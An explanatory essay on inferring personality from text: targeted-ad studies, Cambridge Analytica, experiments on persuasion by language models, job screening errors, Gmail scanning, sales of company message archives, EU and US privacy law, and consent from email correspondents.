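Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the campaigns did not adequately control for other differences between the people who saw each ad. These differences arise because a platform's algorithm chooses a different mix of users for each ad, even during a test, as Braun and Schwartz (2024) explain in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*. Comparing two ads therefore combines the effect of the wording with the effect of who saw each ad.

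A made-up case shows how large this error could be. Suppose an audience of introverts contains keen shoppers, who make 3 purchases per 10,000 people whichever ad they see, and occasional shoppers, who make 1. The algorithm shows the matching ad to a group in which 70% are keen shoppers, and the mismatched ad to a group in which 30% are. The purchase rates will be 2.4 and 1.6 per 10,000, so the matching ad appears 1.5 times as effective, almost the figure from the beauty campaign, although neither ad influenced anyone.

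Matching may still have had an effect. Matz and colleagues regard their results as conservative, since a full record of someone's behaviour would reveal more about their personality than one Like. But the campaigns can't establish how large the effect was. A better experiment would randomly assign each person to an ad, then count purchases by everyone in both groups, including people the platform never showed the ad to.

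### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that filed for bankruptcy in 2018, tried to apply the same idea to elections. *Opinion of the Commission*, which Phillips wrote for the US Federal Trade Commission, the agency that enforces consumer protection law, describes how the company obtained the data. The Commission accepted this account because the company did not contest it.

In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, ran an app that paid Americans a few dollars to answer a survey and share their Facebook data. At first, half of them refused to share it. The app then displayed a message saying it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information", but it collected their Facebook user IDs, which lead to their profiles. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people in the US gave permission. Facebook also let the app collect names,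 birthdates, locations and Likes from 50 to 65 million of their friends, who had never used the app.

Kogan used the survey answers to train a model that predicted personality from Likes, then applied it to the friends. He generally trusted a score only if the person had liked at least ten pages. His company matched the scores to US voter records and sent the results to Cambridge Analytica's parent group, which could then look up a named voter's predicted personality.

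The ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, examined 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data in its investigation of Cambridge Analytica. The firm had personality data on about 30 million US voters, but it mostly used standard methods and free software. Its predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data, and some of its staff doubted them. The firm also advertised that it had "5,000 data points" on each American adult, which appears to have been an exaggeration.

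The ICO suspected that campaigners used some of the data in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine which data, if any, informed a particular part of a campaign. It also concluded that Cambridge Analytica took no part in Britain's referendum on leaving the EU, beyond some early enquiries. Neither regulator measured whether the ads changed anyone's vote. There is therefore no good evidence that the firm swung an election, though the evidence doesn't rule out a small effect.

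Cambridge Analytica wronged millions of people even if it persuaded none of them. Facebook paid a £500,000 fine in Britain, and the US Federal Trade Commission fined it $5 billion for deceiving users about their control over their data.

### Messages written by AI

Cambridge Analytica's clients still needed people to write a different message for each kind of voter. A language model can write these messages almost for free. In 2024 Matz and colleagues tested model-written messages in seven small studies with 1,788 participants in total. They used prompts such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and measured participants' traits with questionnaires.

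Of 33 tests, 30 gave results in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. In one study of 471 people, each standard deviation increase in extraversion was associated with a 0.29 standard deviation stronger preference for the ad aimed at extraverts. Telling participants that an AI had tailored the ads to personality types made no detectable difference. Ads matched to agreeableness had no reliable effect in any of the studies.

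The effects on spending were less consistent. In the final study, 297 people saw ads written for their strongest trait. When the first ad they saw for a weekend in Rome was personalised, they were willing to pay $117 more on average than when it was generic. Personalised ads for trainers brought no clear gain. In an earlier study, 320 people rated matching messages as more effective but were not clearly willing to pay more. All these amounts were hypothetical.

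An advertiser who inferred traits from text would see smaller effects than one who used questionnaire scores. If the inferred scores correlate at 0.29 with questionnaire scores, and their errors are unrelated to people's taste in ads, an effect of 0.29 standard deviations shrinks to 0.29 × 0.29, or about 0.08 standard deviations.

Matching can also make political ads more persuasive, at least in people's ratings. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* used ten ads that had run on Facebook in the UK. Two groups, of 440 and 804 people, rated an ad as more persuasive when its appeal was closer to their level of openness. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* tested pop-up warnings on similar ads. The warnings did not remove the benefit of matching, so telling people about targeting may do little to protect them from it.

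### Persuasion in conversation

A chatbot can also respond to a person's objections. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant defended a randomly assigned side against GPT-4 or another person. In half of the conditions, the opponent was told the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics.

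When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a human who had no information (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human in 64% of the cases where they differed. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 22%, which could have been chance. Human debaters did not clearly benefit from knowing about their opponents.

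*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a conversation. The average conversation shifted opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group, and in one of the studies over a third of the effect remained a month later.

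Personalisation added only 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1. None of the methods used personality scores. The simplest gave the model a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. The others also used nine demographic and political facts to train either the language model or a reward model that picked the most persuasive reply.

Other changes had larger effects. Instructing the models to offer facts and evidence added 2.3 points compared with just telling them to be persuasive. Using a reward model without personal information increased the open models' effect by the same amount. However, the instruction to offer facts made the models' claims less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

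| Study | Participants | What the researchers knew about them | Effect of personalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues, 2017, beauty ads | 3.1 million | One Like each | 1.54 times the odds of a purchase, compared with mismatched ads |
| Matz and colleagues, 2024, Rome ads | 297 | Questionnaire scores | $117 more in stated willingness to pay, compared with generic ads |
| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 | Six demographic and political facts | About 1.5 times the odds of higher agreement, compared with GPT-4 without the facts |
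| Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations | 76,977 | Opinions, and in some tests nine other facts | 0.43 points out of 100, compared with no personalisation |

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the difference is due to sample size. Salvi and colleagues had only 150 participants in each of the two GPT-4 conditions, so their estimate is imprecise. Small studies also tend to overestimate the effects they detect, because a small effect reaches statistical significance in a small sample only when chance inflates it.

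The studies also made different comparisons. Extraverts may respond better to an ad for extraverts than to one for introverts because the ad for introverts puts them off, in which case a generic ad might do just as well as the matching one. And people can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their opinion or buying anything.

The format of the conversations may also matter. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of a debate, so choosing the right argument for the person helped. The models Hackenburg and colleagues tested could reply up to ten times and offer many arguments. Even without personal information, they received evidence of a participant's views as the conversation went on.

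Further research has not yet settled the question. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, stress that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it when they found no benefit from demographic tailoring. The review *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* considers recent evidence for AI persuasion stronger than the early evidence. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) still describes mixed results, including experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations.

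*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) tested personalised charity appeals in two experiments. Personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. Appeals personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both. An advertiser who relies on inference will make many such mistakes. If a correct guess raises the average donation by $1, a wrong guess lowers it by $1, and 60% of guesses are correct, the charity gains only 20 cents per person.

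Personality matching probably works modestly for some products and adds little to a well-argued political conversation. A ban on personalised persuasion alone would therefore still allow the stronger methods in the British study.

### Screening applicants and employees

An employer might infer personality from job applicants' cover letters. Mistakes are much more serious here than in advertising, and they can outnumber correct results even if the test sounds fairly accurate.

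Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them have a trait the employer wants to avoid, such as very low conscientiousness. A test correctly classifies 70% of the people who have the trait and 70% of those who don't. It flags 70 people with the trait and 270 without it, so only about 21% of the 340 people flagged have the trait. If the employer rejects everyone flagged, it turns away 270 people by mistake, while 30 people with the trait pass the test.

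There are so many false alarms because people without the trait outnumber those with it by nine to one. Even if the test were right 90% of the time, only half of the people it flagged would have the trait. In practice, its accuracy might not reach 70%. If inferred and questionnaire scores correlate at 0.29 and both follow a bell curve, a test that is equally accurate for people with and without the trait is right only about 61% of the time. It would flag about 410 people, about 15% of whom would have the trait.

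A trait is also only a rough guide to job performance. If questionnaire scores for conscientiousness have a correlation of 0.2 with performance, scores inferred from a cover letter might have a correlation of about 0.29 × 0.2, or 0.06, which would put two applicants in the right order 52% of the time. Applicants who had a chatbot write their letters might also appear more conscientious than they are. An employer would learn more from a short sample of the work itself, and applicants would know what the employer was judging.

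If many employers bought the same software, they could all reject an applicant it misjudged. Employees can hardly refuse when a company analyses their work email for signs of anxiety or disloyalty, and they may stop emailing colleagues for help.

The same error rates are easier to accept in health screening if the clinic only offers the 340 flagged people a proper questionnaire. The 270 people flagged by mistake then lose a few minutes each. The clinic should still not treat the other 660 as healthy, because 30 of them have the condition.

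### Prices, fraud and impersonation

Shops could use inferred traits to estimate the most each customer would pay. In one of the 2024 studies by Matz and colleagues, extraverts were willing to spend more on an iPhone whichever ad they saw. Suppose a phone costs a shop $400, and one customer would pay up to $600 for it and another up to $700. If the shop must charge a single price, it earns the most by charging both $600, but if it knows their limits, it can charge the second customer $100 more.

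Individual prices sometimes help the customer with less to spend. If the second customer would pay $900, the shop makes more from one sale at $900 than from two at $600, so the first customer gets no phone unless the shop can offer her a lower price. Personality is a crude guide to the most a customer will pay, and past purchases are probably a better one. Customers would have trouble detecting either method, because they see only their own price.

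Fraudsters could use a victim's traits to decide whom to approach and how. Matz and colleagues (2017) give the related example of casino ads aimed at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. *Sensed but Not Told* cites an experiment in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on people's existing opinions, their involvement and their knowledge of the topic. This suggests personality is only one of several things a fraudster could exploit. Someone with access to an inbox also knows about unpaid bills, family illnesses and expected deliveries, which may be more useful than a personality score.

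Impersonation mainly endangers people who trust the victim. If Tom receives an urgent request for money with Maya's usual greeting and her "Sorry to be a pain!", he may be less suspicious than he should be. A style profile is therefore sensitive even if it reveals nothing about personality. In the debates run by Salvi and colleagues, participants recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three times out of four, but it wasn't imitating a particular person. When their opponent was human, they did no better than chance. Before he pays, Tom should call Maya on a number he already has rather than rely on the message's style to confirm who sent it.

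### Judging a proposed use

The same inference can help one person and harm another, so it makes more sense to judge each use separately than to approve or ban the whole technology. The answers in this table are judgements about typical cases.

| Use | Who benefits? | Does the person know? | What does an error cost? | Can they contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | Mainly the user | Yes, if the software asks first | Some unhelpful advice | Yes, if they can see and correct the conclusions |
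| Research on donated messages | Researchers and perhaps the public | Yes, if the request explained the analysis | A weak or biased finding | They may be able to withdraw, but rarely see their scores |
| Targeted advertising | Mainly the advertiser | Rarely | Usually an irrelevant ad, but more for someone with a gambling problem | Hardly |
| Job screening | Mainly the employer | Often not | A lost job | Only if the employer explains its decision |
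| Individual pricing | Mainly the shop, though some customers pay less | Rarely | A higher price, or no purchase | Hardly, since they can't see other people's prices |

Knowing about the inference protects people only if they can act on that knowledge. A user can delete a coaching app, but an applicant who needs the job may have to accept the test. An inference made to help someone can also harm them if others obtain it, for instance if an insurer learns that an app has flagged a customer as depressed.

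To contest a decision, a person needs to see what was inferred about them and the text it came from, and to reach someone who can change the outcome. Even then, it is hard to disprove a claim about one's own character. An applicant rated careless by the software could take a personality test, but the employer may suspect her of giving the answers that would get her the job. The burden of proof should therefore fall on the employer, who chose the software and can check whether its scores predict job performance.

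## Getting consent to learn from emails and chat logs

A person's inbox or chat log includes messages from her correspondents. They write much of an inbox, but companies usually ask only its owner for permission. If Maya connects her inbox to an AI assistant, for example, her correspondent Tom may never learn that the assistant can read his messages too.

People write private messages for a particular reader. If Tom tells Maya he will miss Thursday's meeting because of a hospital appointment, he expects her to move the meeting. She can tell the committee he is away, but he would be upset if she told them why.

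Software can also infer things from messages that nobody stated. In her email about the one-page draft, Maya wrote that the second table didn't add up. The software could conclude that Tom is careless with figures, although he didn't write the email, doesn't use the software and may have copied the table from another department. Inferences about people's traits are often wrong, and Tom can't correct one he doesn't know about.

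### Contextual integrity

In the article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) and the book *Privacy in Context* (2010), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed a theory of privacy that suits these problems. She argues that protecting privacy requires contextual integrity, which means that information flows by the norms of the setting where people shared it. The information doesn't have to stay secret. A patient who tells her doctor about a drinking problem expects the doctor to tell a specialist if necessary, but not her boss.

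Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features. For Tom's message, they are:

- **Subject:** Tom
- **Sender:** Tom
- **Recipient:** Maya
- **Type of information:** his health
- **Transmission principle** (the terms on which the information flows): in confidence, so that Maya can move the meeting

Changing just one feature can break a norm. If the company behind Maya's assistant stores the message, the company becomes a new recipient. If it uses the message to choose advertisements, it also changes the terms. Consent is only one transmission principle. For example, doctors must report some infections whether or not the patient agrees, and few people think this violates medical privacy.

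A flow of information that breaks a norm may still be justified, because some norms are bad or out of date. So Nissenbaum also considers whose interests the new flow serves, and whether it helps or harms the purposes of the setting. This matters for AI because companies can change people's expectations by doing something for long enough. If most offices let software read their mail, Tom may come to expect it. But if he then stops telling Maya why he can't attend meetings, email has become less useful to both of them.

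The main weakness of contextual integrity is that people disagree about what the norms are. Some would see a work email as a company record, and others as a conversation between two colleagues. The theory can't settle that dispute, but a developer who applies it has to specify who would receive the information and on what terms.

### One inbox with 200 correspondents

Suppose Maya's inbox contains 10,000 messages. She wrote 4,000 of them, and 200 correspondents wrote 30 each. Maya agrees to let an assistant learn from the inbox and asks all 200 correspondents for permission, but only Tom agrees. Maya and Tom wrote 4,030 messages, about 40% of the total, and the other 5,970 come from people who haven't agreed.

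Some of the 4,030 messages also contain other people's words. Many of Maya's replies quote the email she was answering, and if 10 of Tom's messages forward something from a colleague, his permission fully covers only the other 20. Software can remove most quoted text. Maya's remarks about other people, such as "Sorry to hear about the divorce", are harder to remove because they are her own words.

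Waiting for everyone to agree is unlikely to work. If each of 200 correspondents independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would agree is 0.9^200, or less than one in a billion. If each had a 99% chance, it would still be only about 13%.

Refusing doesn't protect a correspondent much either. Suppose Priya, another of the 200, never uses an AI assistant but exchanges email with 200 people of her own. If each of them has a 5% chance of connecting their inbox, 10 will on average, and the chance that none will is about 1 in 28,500. A company that combined those inboxes could have 300 of her messages without dealing with her. Aleksandr Kogan's Facebook app similarly collected data on 200 or more friends for each person who gave permission.

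A developer can avoid much of this problem by using less of the inbox. To learn how Maya writes, the assistant needs only the messages she sent, with quoted text removed. When she asks for help replying to Tom, it can read his latest email without adding anything about him to a profile. The developer needs consent from the 199 other people mainly when it wants to keep or reuse what they wrote.

### The Enron emails

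The best-known collection of private email became public without its writers' consent. Enron, an energy company in Houston, collapsed in 2001. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees US wholesale electricity markets, obtained Enron employees' emails while investigating whether companies had manipulated prices in the western states. It published the emails online in March 2003. They included family news and personal finances as well as messages about power trading, and the regulator withdrew some of them after complaints.

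Leslie Kaelbling, a computer scientist at MIT, bought a copy of the Enron emails for research. Colleagues at the research institute SRI repaired it, and William Cohen of Carnegie Mellon University then put it on his website. This version contains about half a million messages from the accounts of about 150 people, mostly senior managers. Cohen deleted some messages when former employees asked, and he reminded researchers that many of the people involved had nothing to do with the company's wrongdoing.

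A network that Stanford University researchers built from the collection contains 36,692 email addresses, about 245 per account. The collection clearly exposed far more correspondents than account holders, even though some people had several addresses and some addresses belonged to mailing lists.

Researchers have used the Enron emails to develop spam filters, sort messages into folders, study office hierarchies and identify authors by their style. In 2020 the research group EleutherAI included them in The Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models. *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* (Huang, Shao and Chang, 2022) showed that a model trained on The Pile could reproduce some of the email addresses.

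The regulator had a reasonable argument for publishing evidence so the public could check its findings about the market, but that argument doesn't extend to a trader's messages to his wife. Public messages can cause harm when someone puts them to a new use, even if researchers could defend using these emails on the grounds that they were already public and no comparable collection existed. Ten years after the emails were released, the software company Nuix found more than 10,000 items containing personal information, such as credit card and Social Security numbers, in a version still circulating.

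The purpose of the research also matters, because a study that infers a particular trader's personality draws conclusions about him, which a spam filter doesn't need to do. Researchers now have better sources for personality studies, such as the ChatGPT histories that people donated to Zaman and Garimella, although donors can't consent for everyone they mention either.

### Gmail's advertisements

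In 2004, Google launched Gmail, a free email service supported by advertising. From the start, software scanned the text of messages and displayed related ads beside them. Gmail users had accepted Google's terms of service, but the people who wrote to them might never have seen those terms.

Gmail users and non-users sued Google for scanning their emails. Google argued that people who write to a Gmail address can't be surprised that Google processes their mail, just as someone who writes to a businessman can't be surprised that his assistant opens the letter. In 2013 Lucy Koh, a federal judge in California, refused to dismiss most of the claims and found that neither group had clearly agreed to the scanning. The next year she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because some of them might have known about the scanning and accepted it.

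In 2015 Daniel Matera, who had no Gmail account, brought a new suit against Google on behalf of non-users. He had never accepted Google's terms, but he could hardly avoid writing to people who had. The parties first proposed a settlement that would have let Google scan messages for advertising after they reached the recipient's inbox. Judge Lucy Koh rejected it in March 2017, partly because the proposed notice didn't clearly tell non-users that Google scanned their emails.

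That June, Google announced that it would stop using the content of Gmail to personalise ads. In the final settlement, which Koh approved in 2018, Google agreed not to scan mail in transit for advertising for at least three years, though it could still scan for spam and malware. The non-users received no money, and after the three years they had to rely mainly on Google's policy.

Until October 16, 2026, Google's policy ruled out personalised ads based on content from Gmail, Drive or Photos. The new policy, quoted in *Blink and you missed it* (Ghedin, 2026), makes an exception for users who decide to share that content with another part of Google where ads are personalised.

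Google doesn't scan every inbox for ads under this rule. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who connects Gmail to Google Search to find restaurants near a hotel she has booked. The booking could also influence her ads, although Google says it doesn't give advertisers users' names or email addresses without permission. *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how the change affects ads in AI Mode, the chatbot version of Google Search.

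Using emails to choose ads is different from using them to train a model. *Gemini Could Be Poking Through Your Emails* (Hively, 2026) reports Google's claim that Gemini doesn't learn directly from users' inboxes. A user who believes that claim could still object to having their emails used to choose ads.

The exception is more respectful of users than the 2004 scanning was, because users have to connect Gmail first. But someone who connects it to get restaurant suggestions may not realise that her choice also covers advertising. A separate question about ads would make this clear. The exception also raises Matera's complaint again. If Maya's sister emails her about a pregnancy, Maya's choice could let that news affect which ads Maya sees, and her sister has no setting to prevent this. The harm is probably small, because Google already stores the email and Maya already knows the news. It would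 be greater if Google used the email to build a profile of the sister.

### The trade in work messages

AI companies have also started to buy private messages in bulk from employers. AI agents can practise office tasks in simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement-learning gyms, and the builders of these simulations want records of how real offices work.

Failed startups were among the early sellers of emails and chat logs. The video captioning company cielo24 received "hundreds of thousands of dollars" for 13 years of Slack messages, emails and other files, according to a Forbes article excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reported that SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups shut down, had handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, worth $10,000 to $100,000 each.

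By October 2026, its sales platform had handled over 150, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026). One founder made about $25,000 from his company's code and expected around $15,000 more for its workspace data. Data brokers have offered other companies between $350,000 and $1.8 million for their internal files, according to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026).

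The largest known sale followed the closure of Spirit Airlines, a US carrier, in May. Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026) reported in August that Google would pay $10 million for the data and use it to improve its products and AI models. The data included an estimated 100 million emails and 500 million messages from Microsoft Teams, an office chat service. Google was paying less than 2 cents per message, even if the payroll records, contracts and other files were worth nothing.

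Hong (2026) reported in *'Adding insult to injury'* that the flight attendants' union objected that the data was confidential. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, supported the union in *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers' Data. That Can't Fly*. They pointed out that staff messages could reveal union organising, disabilities or family troubles. Employees who wrote these messages to do their jobs couldn't have expected an AI company to buy them.

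Google planned to have identifying details removed before it received the data. Under the August terms, it would choose and pay the firm that removed them, and the process had to preserve "referential integrity", according to Constantin (2026), in *Spirit Airlines data*. In a database, this means keeping the links between records. If the process replaces a worker's name with "Employee 4417", it must use the same label in all her records. An AI agent needs these links to follow a conversation, but they also let a reader combine clues about one person from different records. In October, 121 members of Congress warned in a letter that removing names might not make the data anonymous, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*.

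After the union objected, Google agreed to exclude medical data, drug and alcohol test results, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also promised not to re-identify anyone and accepted a review by an independent assessor chosen jointly with the union. Smalley (2026) reported in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* that the union withdrew its objection on November 9 and a bankruptcy judge approved the sale on November 17.

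These terms show that workers can get better protection if someone negotiates for them. Most US workers have no union, though, and an agreement made for employees isn't consent from a supplier or relative who wrote to them. It is also unclear how much AI companies gain from real messages. According to *MIT Technology Review*, no company has published a test comparing these messages with other training data, such as invented offices or messages from paid volunteers.

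Legislators in Washington state are promoting a bill that would stop employers from selling workers' messages for AI training, even with the workers' names removed, Wilkins (2026) reported on December 2 in *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails*. The bill would therefore ban sales like Spirit's, whatever safeguards the buyer accepted.

### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires an organisation to have a legal basis for each use of personal data. Maya's consent can be the basis for using her own data. For Tom's data, the company will usually have to rely on "legitimate interests". The company must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and show that Tom's interests don't outweigh its own. That balance depends partly on what Tom could reasonably expect. The company could probably use his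 email to help Maya reply, but probably couldn't keep a personality profile of him.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interests can sometimes justify training AI models. A company must still tell people in Tom's position what it is doing, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects data for one purpose also can't use it for an incompatible one, unless the person consents or a law allows it. Whether two purposes are compatible depends partly on the setting in which the organisation collected the data and on its relationship with the person, much as in Nissenbaum's theory. An airline that kept emails to organise its flights would struggle to argue that selling those emails for AI training was compatible. Scientific researchers have more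 freedom to reuse data, provided that they protect it.

EU law has stricter rules for data that reveals someone's health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation or trade union membership. A company needs explicit consent or another specific exception to process it. In a Lithuanian case in 2022, the EU's highest court ruled that these rules also cover facts a reader can infer, such as a man's sexual orientation from his partner's name. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that if a company collects mixed data in bulk and can't separate it, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the rules, and almost any inbox contains such an item.

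Big Five scores aren't on the list of sensitive data. A neuroticism score could still count as health data if a company used it as a sign of anxiety or depression. Either way, a score linked to an identifiable person is personal data, and that person can normally ask to see it.

The GDPR doesn't apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", which includes private correspondence, so someone could run a model on their own computer to search their family's emails without asking anyone. The exemption doesn't cover the company that supplies an online assistant, or a person's use of email at work. It also wouldn't cover someone who published the emails, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2003 that putting information about other people on a public website isn't a household activity.

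The ePrivacy Directive, another EU law, protects communications themselves. It generally forbids anyone except the users from intercepting or storing messages without the consent of "the users concerned". It has covered webmail since December 2020. Regulators have argued that analysing the content of messages requires everyone's consent, so a provider can't safely assume that Maya's is enough.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to narrow the definition of personal data and to state that legitimate interests can cover AI development. The existing rules apply until the EU replaces them, so developers should check the proposal's progress before relying on it.

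Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or poverty in ways that harmfully distort their behaviour. A chatbot that used signs of desperation in someone's emails to sell them a ruinous loan might meet these conditions, but an ad matched to a reader's extraversion rarely would.

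The EU AI Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban appears not to cover systems that analyse only what a text says. The Act defines emotion recognition as relying on biometric data, such as faces or voices, and the Commission's guidelines of February 2025 exclude text-only analysis. Software that inferred an employee's mood from her typing rhythm would be covered, because that is biometric data. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the ban itself doesn't contain the word "biometric", so a court could read it more broadly. Personality traits aren't emotions, however, so the ban may not apply to an employer that scans emails for anxious personalities, though the employer would still have to comply with the GDPR.

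### US wiretap law

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, so many disputes about reading email rely on wiretapping laws. Under the federal Wiretap Act, the consent of one party to a conversation is normally enough to make intercepting it legal. California's Invasion of Privacy Act requires the consent of all parties, and people can claim $5,000 for each violation.

Yahoo, like Google, scanned its users' emails for advertising, and people without Yahoo accounts sued. In 2014 Judge Koh dismissed their federal wiretap claims because Yahoo's users had consented, but she let the claims under California law continue because the non-users had not. So if Maya agrees to let a company intercept her mail, her consent may be enough under federal law, but her correspondent Tom can still object in California.

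Both laws mainly cover messages in transit, so an assistant that searches emails after delivery is harder to challenge as a wiretap. This may also help Google defend the October exception. The federal Stored Communications Act protects stored messages, but its limits on disclosure apply to companies that offer a service to the public. They probably do little to stop an employer from selling messages stored on its own internal system.

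Recent lawsuits concern companies that supply AI to one side of a conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned customer service lines alleged that Google's software listened in and suggested replies to the staff. Google argued that it was only a tool of the businesses they had called. In February 2025, a federal judge in California let the case proceed because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI, whether or not it did. Other judges require evidence that the supplier actually used the data that way. If courts apply the capability test to email, developers would be safer with contracts and systems that make it impossible for them to use messages for their own purposes.

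In *Thele v. Google*, which began in November 2025, the plaintiff alleges that Google turned Gemini on by default in Gmail and its chat and video services, giving it access to private communications without consent. That month, Google publicly denied changing users' settings or using Gmail content to train Gemini. The suit raises the question of whether leaving a default setting alone counts as consent.

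Unclear terms can lead to a lawsuit even when a company hasn't misused any data. In an earlier case, filed in January 2025, a LinkedIn customer accused the company of training AI on private messages, largely because of how it had changed its privacy policy. He dropped the case days later, after LinkedIn showed that it had not trained on them.

State privacy laws fill some of the gaps. California's main privacy law treats the contents of a person's emails and texts as sensitive unless the business was the intended recipient, and it counts inferences about a person as personal information. It has covered employees since 2023, though Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji point out that most US privacy laws exclude workers.

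### How users judge inferences

Consent means little if people don't understand what their messages reveal. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, tested this understanding in 240 US adults. Each participant read four short texts and judged which of eight facts, such as the writer's age, income or birthplace, a language model could infer from each. A model could infer only one of the facts from each text, but participants didn't know that.

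In one study, participants did only slightly better than chance at spotting which of eight types of fact a text gave away. They got half a mark for ticking the right one and up to half for ruling out the other seven, so ticking everything or nothing would score 0.5. Nearly half expressed concern once they learned what the text gave away, and their concern varied little with the type of fact.

The researchers then asked participants to rewrite each text to hide the fact, and a language model tried to infer it again. The rewrites worked in 28% of cases, which was better than Rescriber, a tool that removes personal details, but worse than rewrites by ChatGPT. Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy because the clue usually remained in different words. Making the text vaguer worked better. If Maya wants to hide where she lives, she first has to notice that the name of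 her train stop is a clue. She could then write "I took the train past the stadium", which reveals less.

The texts were artificial comments rather than real emails, and about 43% of the participants had a professional degree or doctorate. The wider public might do worse, but people may be better at spotting clues in their own messages than in a stranger's.

People seem less alarmed by inferences about themselves than one might expect. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that shows what a model could infer from a person's ChatGPT history and links each inference to the messages behind it. In their example, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still finish some work that night. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

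Eighteen regular ChatGPT users judged 215 inferences about themselves. They were more often curious than distressed, but most found at least one inference uncomfortable. Some objected because an inference was wrong or misrepresented them. Others accepted that it was true but wanted it hidden, or thought the system had no need to know it. Participants were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the inferences than with the chatbot's own provider using them.

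This pattern fits contextual integrity, since the same conclusion became less acceptable when it went to a new recipient. However, the sample was only eighteen people, and they were probably relaxed about privacy, since they had agreed to upload their chat histories. They also judged conclusions about themselves, which they could check and might benefit from. The manager who receives the sick-leave note might react differently to an inference that her staff are afraid of her. Developers would learn more about inboxes from a study of correspondents' views than from another study of account holders.

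### The comparison with spam filtering

Email providers have scanned messages for spam for decades, and hardly anyone asks correspondents for permission. Some people argue that software that reads an email to draft a reply is no worse. Both processes are automatic and help the recipient deal with her mail. Providers even train spam filters on the emails that users report.

The comparison is fair for some assistants. Suppose the software reads Tom's email about his hospital appointment, drafts the reply "Take all the time you need", and keeps nothing afterwards. It has used Tom's information only to reply to him, as he intended. Maya could have asked a human secretary to do the same. Requiring Tom's written consent would be excessive and would burden people who depend on such tools because of a disability.

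The comparison with a spam filter fails once the assistant keeps or reuses what it has read. A spam filter only sorts messages, but an assistant could store "Tom is having hospital treatment" and use it next week in a draft to his manager, which Maya might send without noticing. A better spam filter also benefits nearly everyone who sends honest mail, whereas Tom gains nothing from an ad based on his illness or a profile of his character.

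The term "automatic reading" covers too many practices to be a useful guide to what is acceptable. Even spam filtering would become objectionable if a provider also used it to list everyone who wrote about debt. It makes more sense to consider what the software keeps, who receives it, and whether the correspondent would recognise the use as part of answering their message.

### What a request for consent must say

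Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. A box that is already ticked doesn't count. These are sensible standards even where the law doesn't require them. A request to learn Maya's style might read:

> May Example Mail learn how you write from the emails you have sent since January 1? We will use the result only to draft emails for you. We will remove text you quoted from other people. We will not estimate your personality, health or politics, choose ads from your emails, or train models for other users. Your assistant will still work if you say no. You can change your mind and delete your style profile in Settings.

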